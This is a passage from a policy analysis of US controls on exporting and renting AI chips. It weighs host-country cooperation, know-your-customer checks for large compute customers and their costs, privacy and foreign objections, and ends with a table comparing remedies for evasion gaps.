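American investigators abroad depend on host governments, which act under their own laws, as Singapore and Malaysia have done. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. Fraud law applies because the alleged lie harmed a supplier, regardless of American rules. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The permit requirement does not affect a Chinese customer who rents chips that stay in Malaysia.

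Singapore could also help BIS find out who controls a customer. Singapore's companies must file the names of their controllers in a government register that police can search but the public cannot. If Singapore agreed to answer BIS's questions from the register, that would expose some front companies, though a nominee who filed false information would still deceive both governments.

The model for wider cooperation is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989. It sets common standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to apply them, whose banks then face closer checks abroad. Egan and Heim wanted a similar body for compute. It would take years to build and would lack the Task Force's broad support, because nearly every government wants to stop money laundering, while many would like to host Chinese data centre customers.

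For now Washington relies on the threats against tolerant countries that BIS put in the November rule. Countries may respond to threats by adding a new permit form more readily than by policing with determination. BIS could also offer incentives, such as dropping the licence requirement for a country whose data centres check every large customer.

### Objections and replies

Cloud companies' first objection is the cost. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, according to figures cited by Egan and Heim, but banks check hundreds of millions of accounts. If 2,000 compute customers passed the GPT-4 threshold and each check cost $50,000, a generous guess, the total would be $100 million. Each of those customers would have spent about $70 million on chips, judging by Heim and Egan's price for a larger run, so the check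 would add less than 0.1 per cent to that. Cost is a much stronger objection to checking every small account, but none of these schemes needs to do that.

Privacy advocates can point to the $10,000 threshold for bank cash reports, which dates from 1972, when it was worth about $80,000 in today's money. Congress never raised it, and banks now file some 20 million of these reports a year. A fixed compute threshold would likewise cover more customers as chips got cheaper, until it reached ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim would have the government review the threshold regularly, but that may not reassure privacy advocates, because better algorithms give officials a reason to lower it. A limit written into the statute, which only Congress could reduce, would be a firmer protection.

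The records are also a target for hackers. To avoid creating a central database, providers could keep their own records and hand them over only on a specific request. But that would make it harder to total a customer's orders across providers and catch split orders. Private set intersection reduces this conflict between privacy and detection but doesn't remove it.

European governments have privacy reasons for caution. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access to registers of company owners as a breach of privacy, and European data protection law limits what a provider may send to American officials. A European provider could keep its records in its own country and answer requests through its own government. Beijing's objection is broader. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported that Beijing protested against putting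 three export control measures into the defence bill. China also summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown features in its chips, which Nvidia denied having. Mandatory location signals would give buyers in many countries some reason to suspect the same, though a signal that only reports a chip's distance cannot switch the chip off.

The most serious objection to making providers check their customers is that customers would move to suppliers outside American control. Heim and Egan feared this themselves, and added that global cloud companies might reorganise as foreign firms. If the duty applied only to American providers, companies like Datasection in Tokyo would gain business. It would be better to attach the duty to the chips, as § 744.24 does, so that anyone who buys advanced American chips must check large customers, whatever the buyer's nationality. BIS could do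 this abroad through its licences, but would need a new statute to do it inside the United States.

A customer could then avoid the checks only by using chips outside the American system, and Huawei makes too few to supply many foreign clouds. This American advantage will shrink as Chinese production grows. The customers who care most about secrecy would leave first. They would pay more for worse chips, which is part of the aim, but American officials would no longer be able to monitor them. Most other customers would have little reason to give up better chips to avoid filling out one form a year.

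### Gaps and remedies compared

A gap is "closed" if a customer could keep using it only by lying or corrupting somebody. The first column covers Egan and Heim's scheme, assuming it includes checks on all large customers. Each of the other columns covers one remedy, assuming it works as its supporters intend.

| Gap | Checks on all large customers | Pooled totals | Reseller duties | Training reports | Chip location | More BIS staff | Host-country help |
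|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American registration avoids identity checks | Closed | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Chinese companies may rent in the United States | Narrowed | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Stakes just below 50 per cent | Narrowed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed |
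| Orders split among unlinked sites | Untouched | Closed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed |
| Unidentified users behind a reseller | Narrowed | Untouched | Closed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed |
| Front companies with nominee owners | Narrowed | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed |
| Chips diverted after sale | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed |
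| Insiders and borrowed accounts | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Narrowed | Untouched | Narrowed | Untouched |
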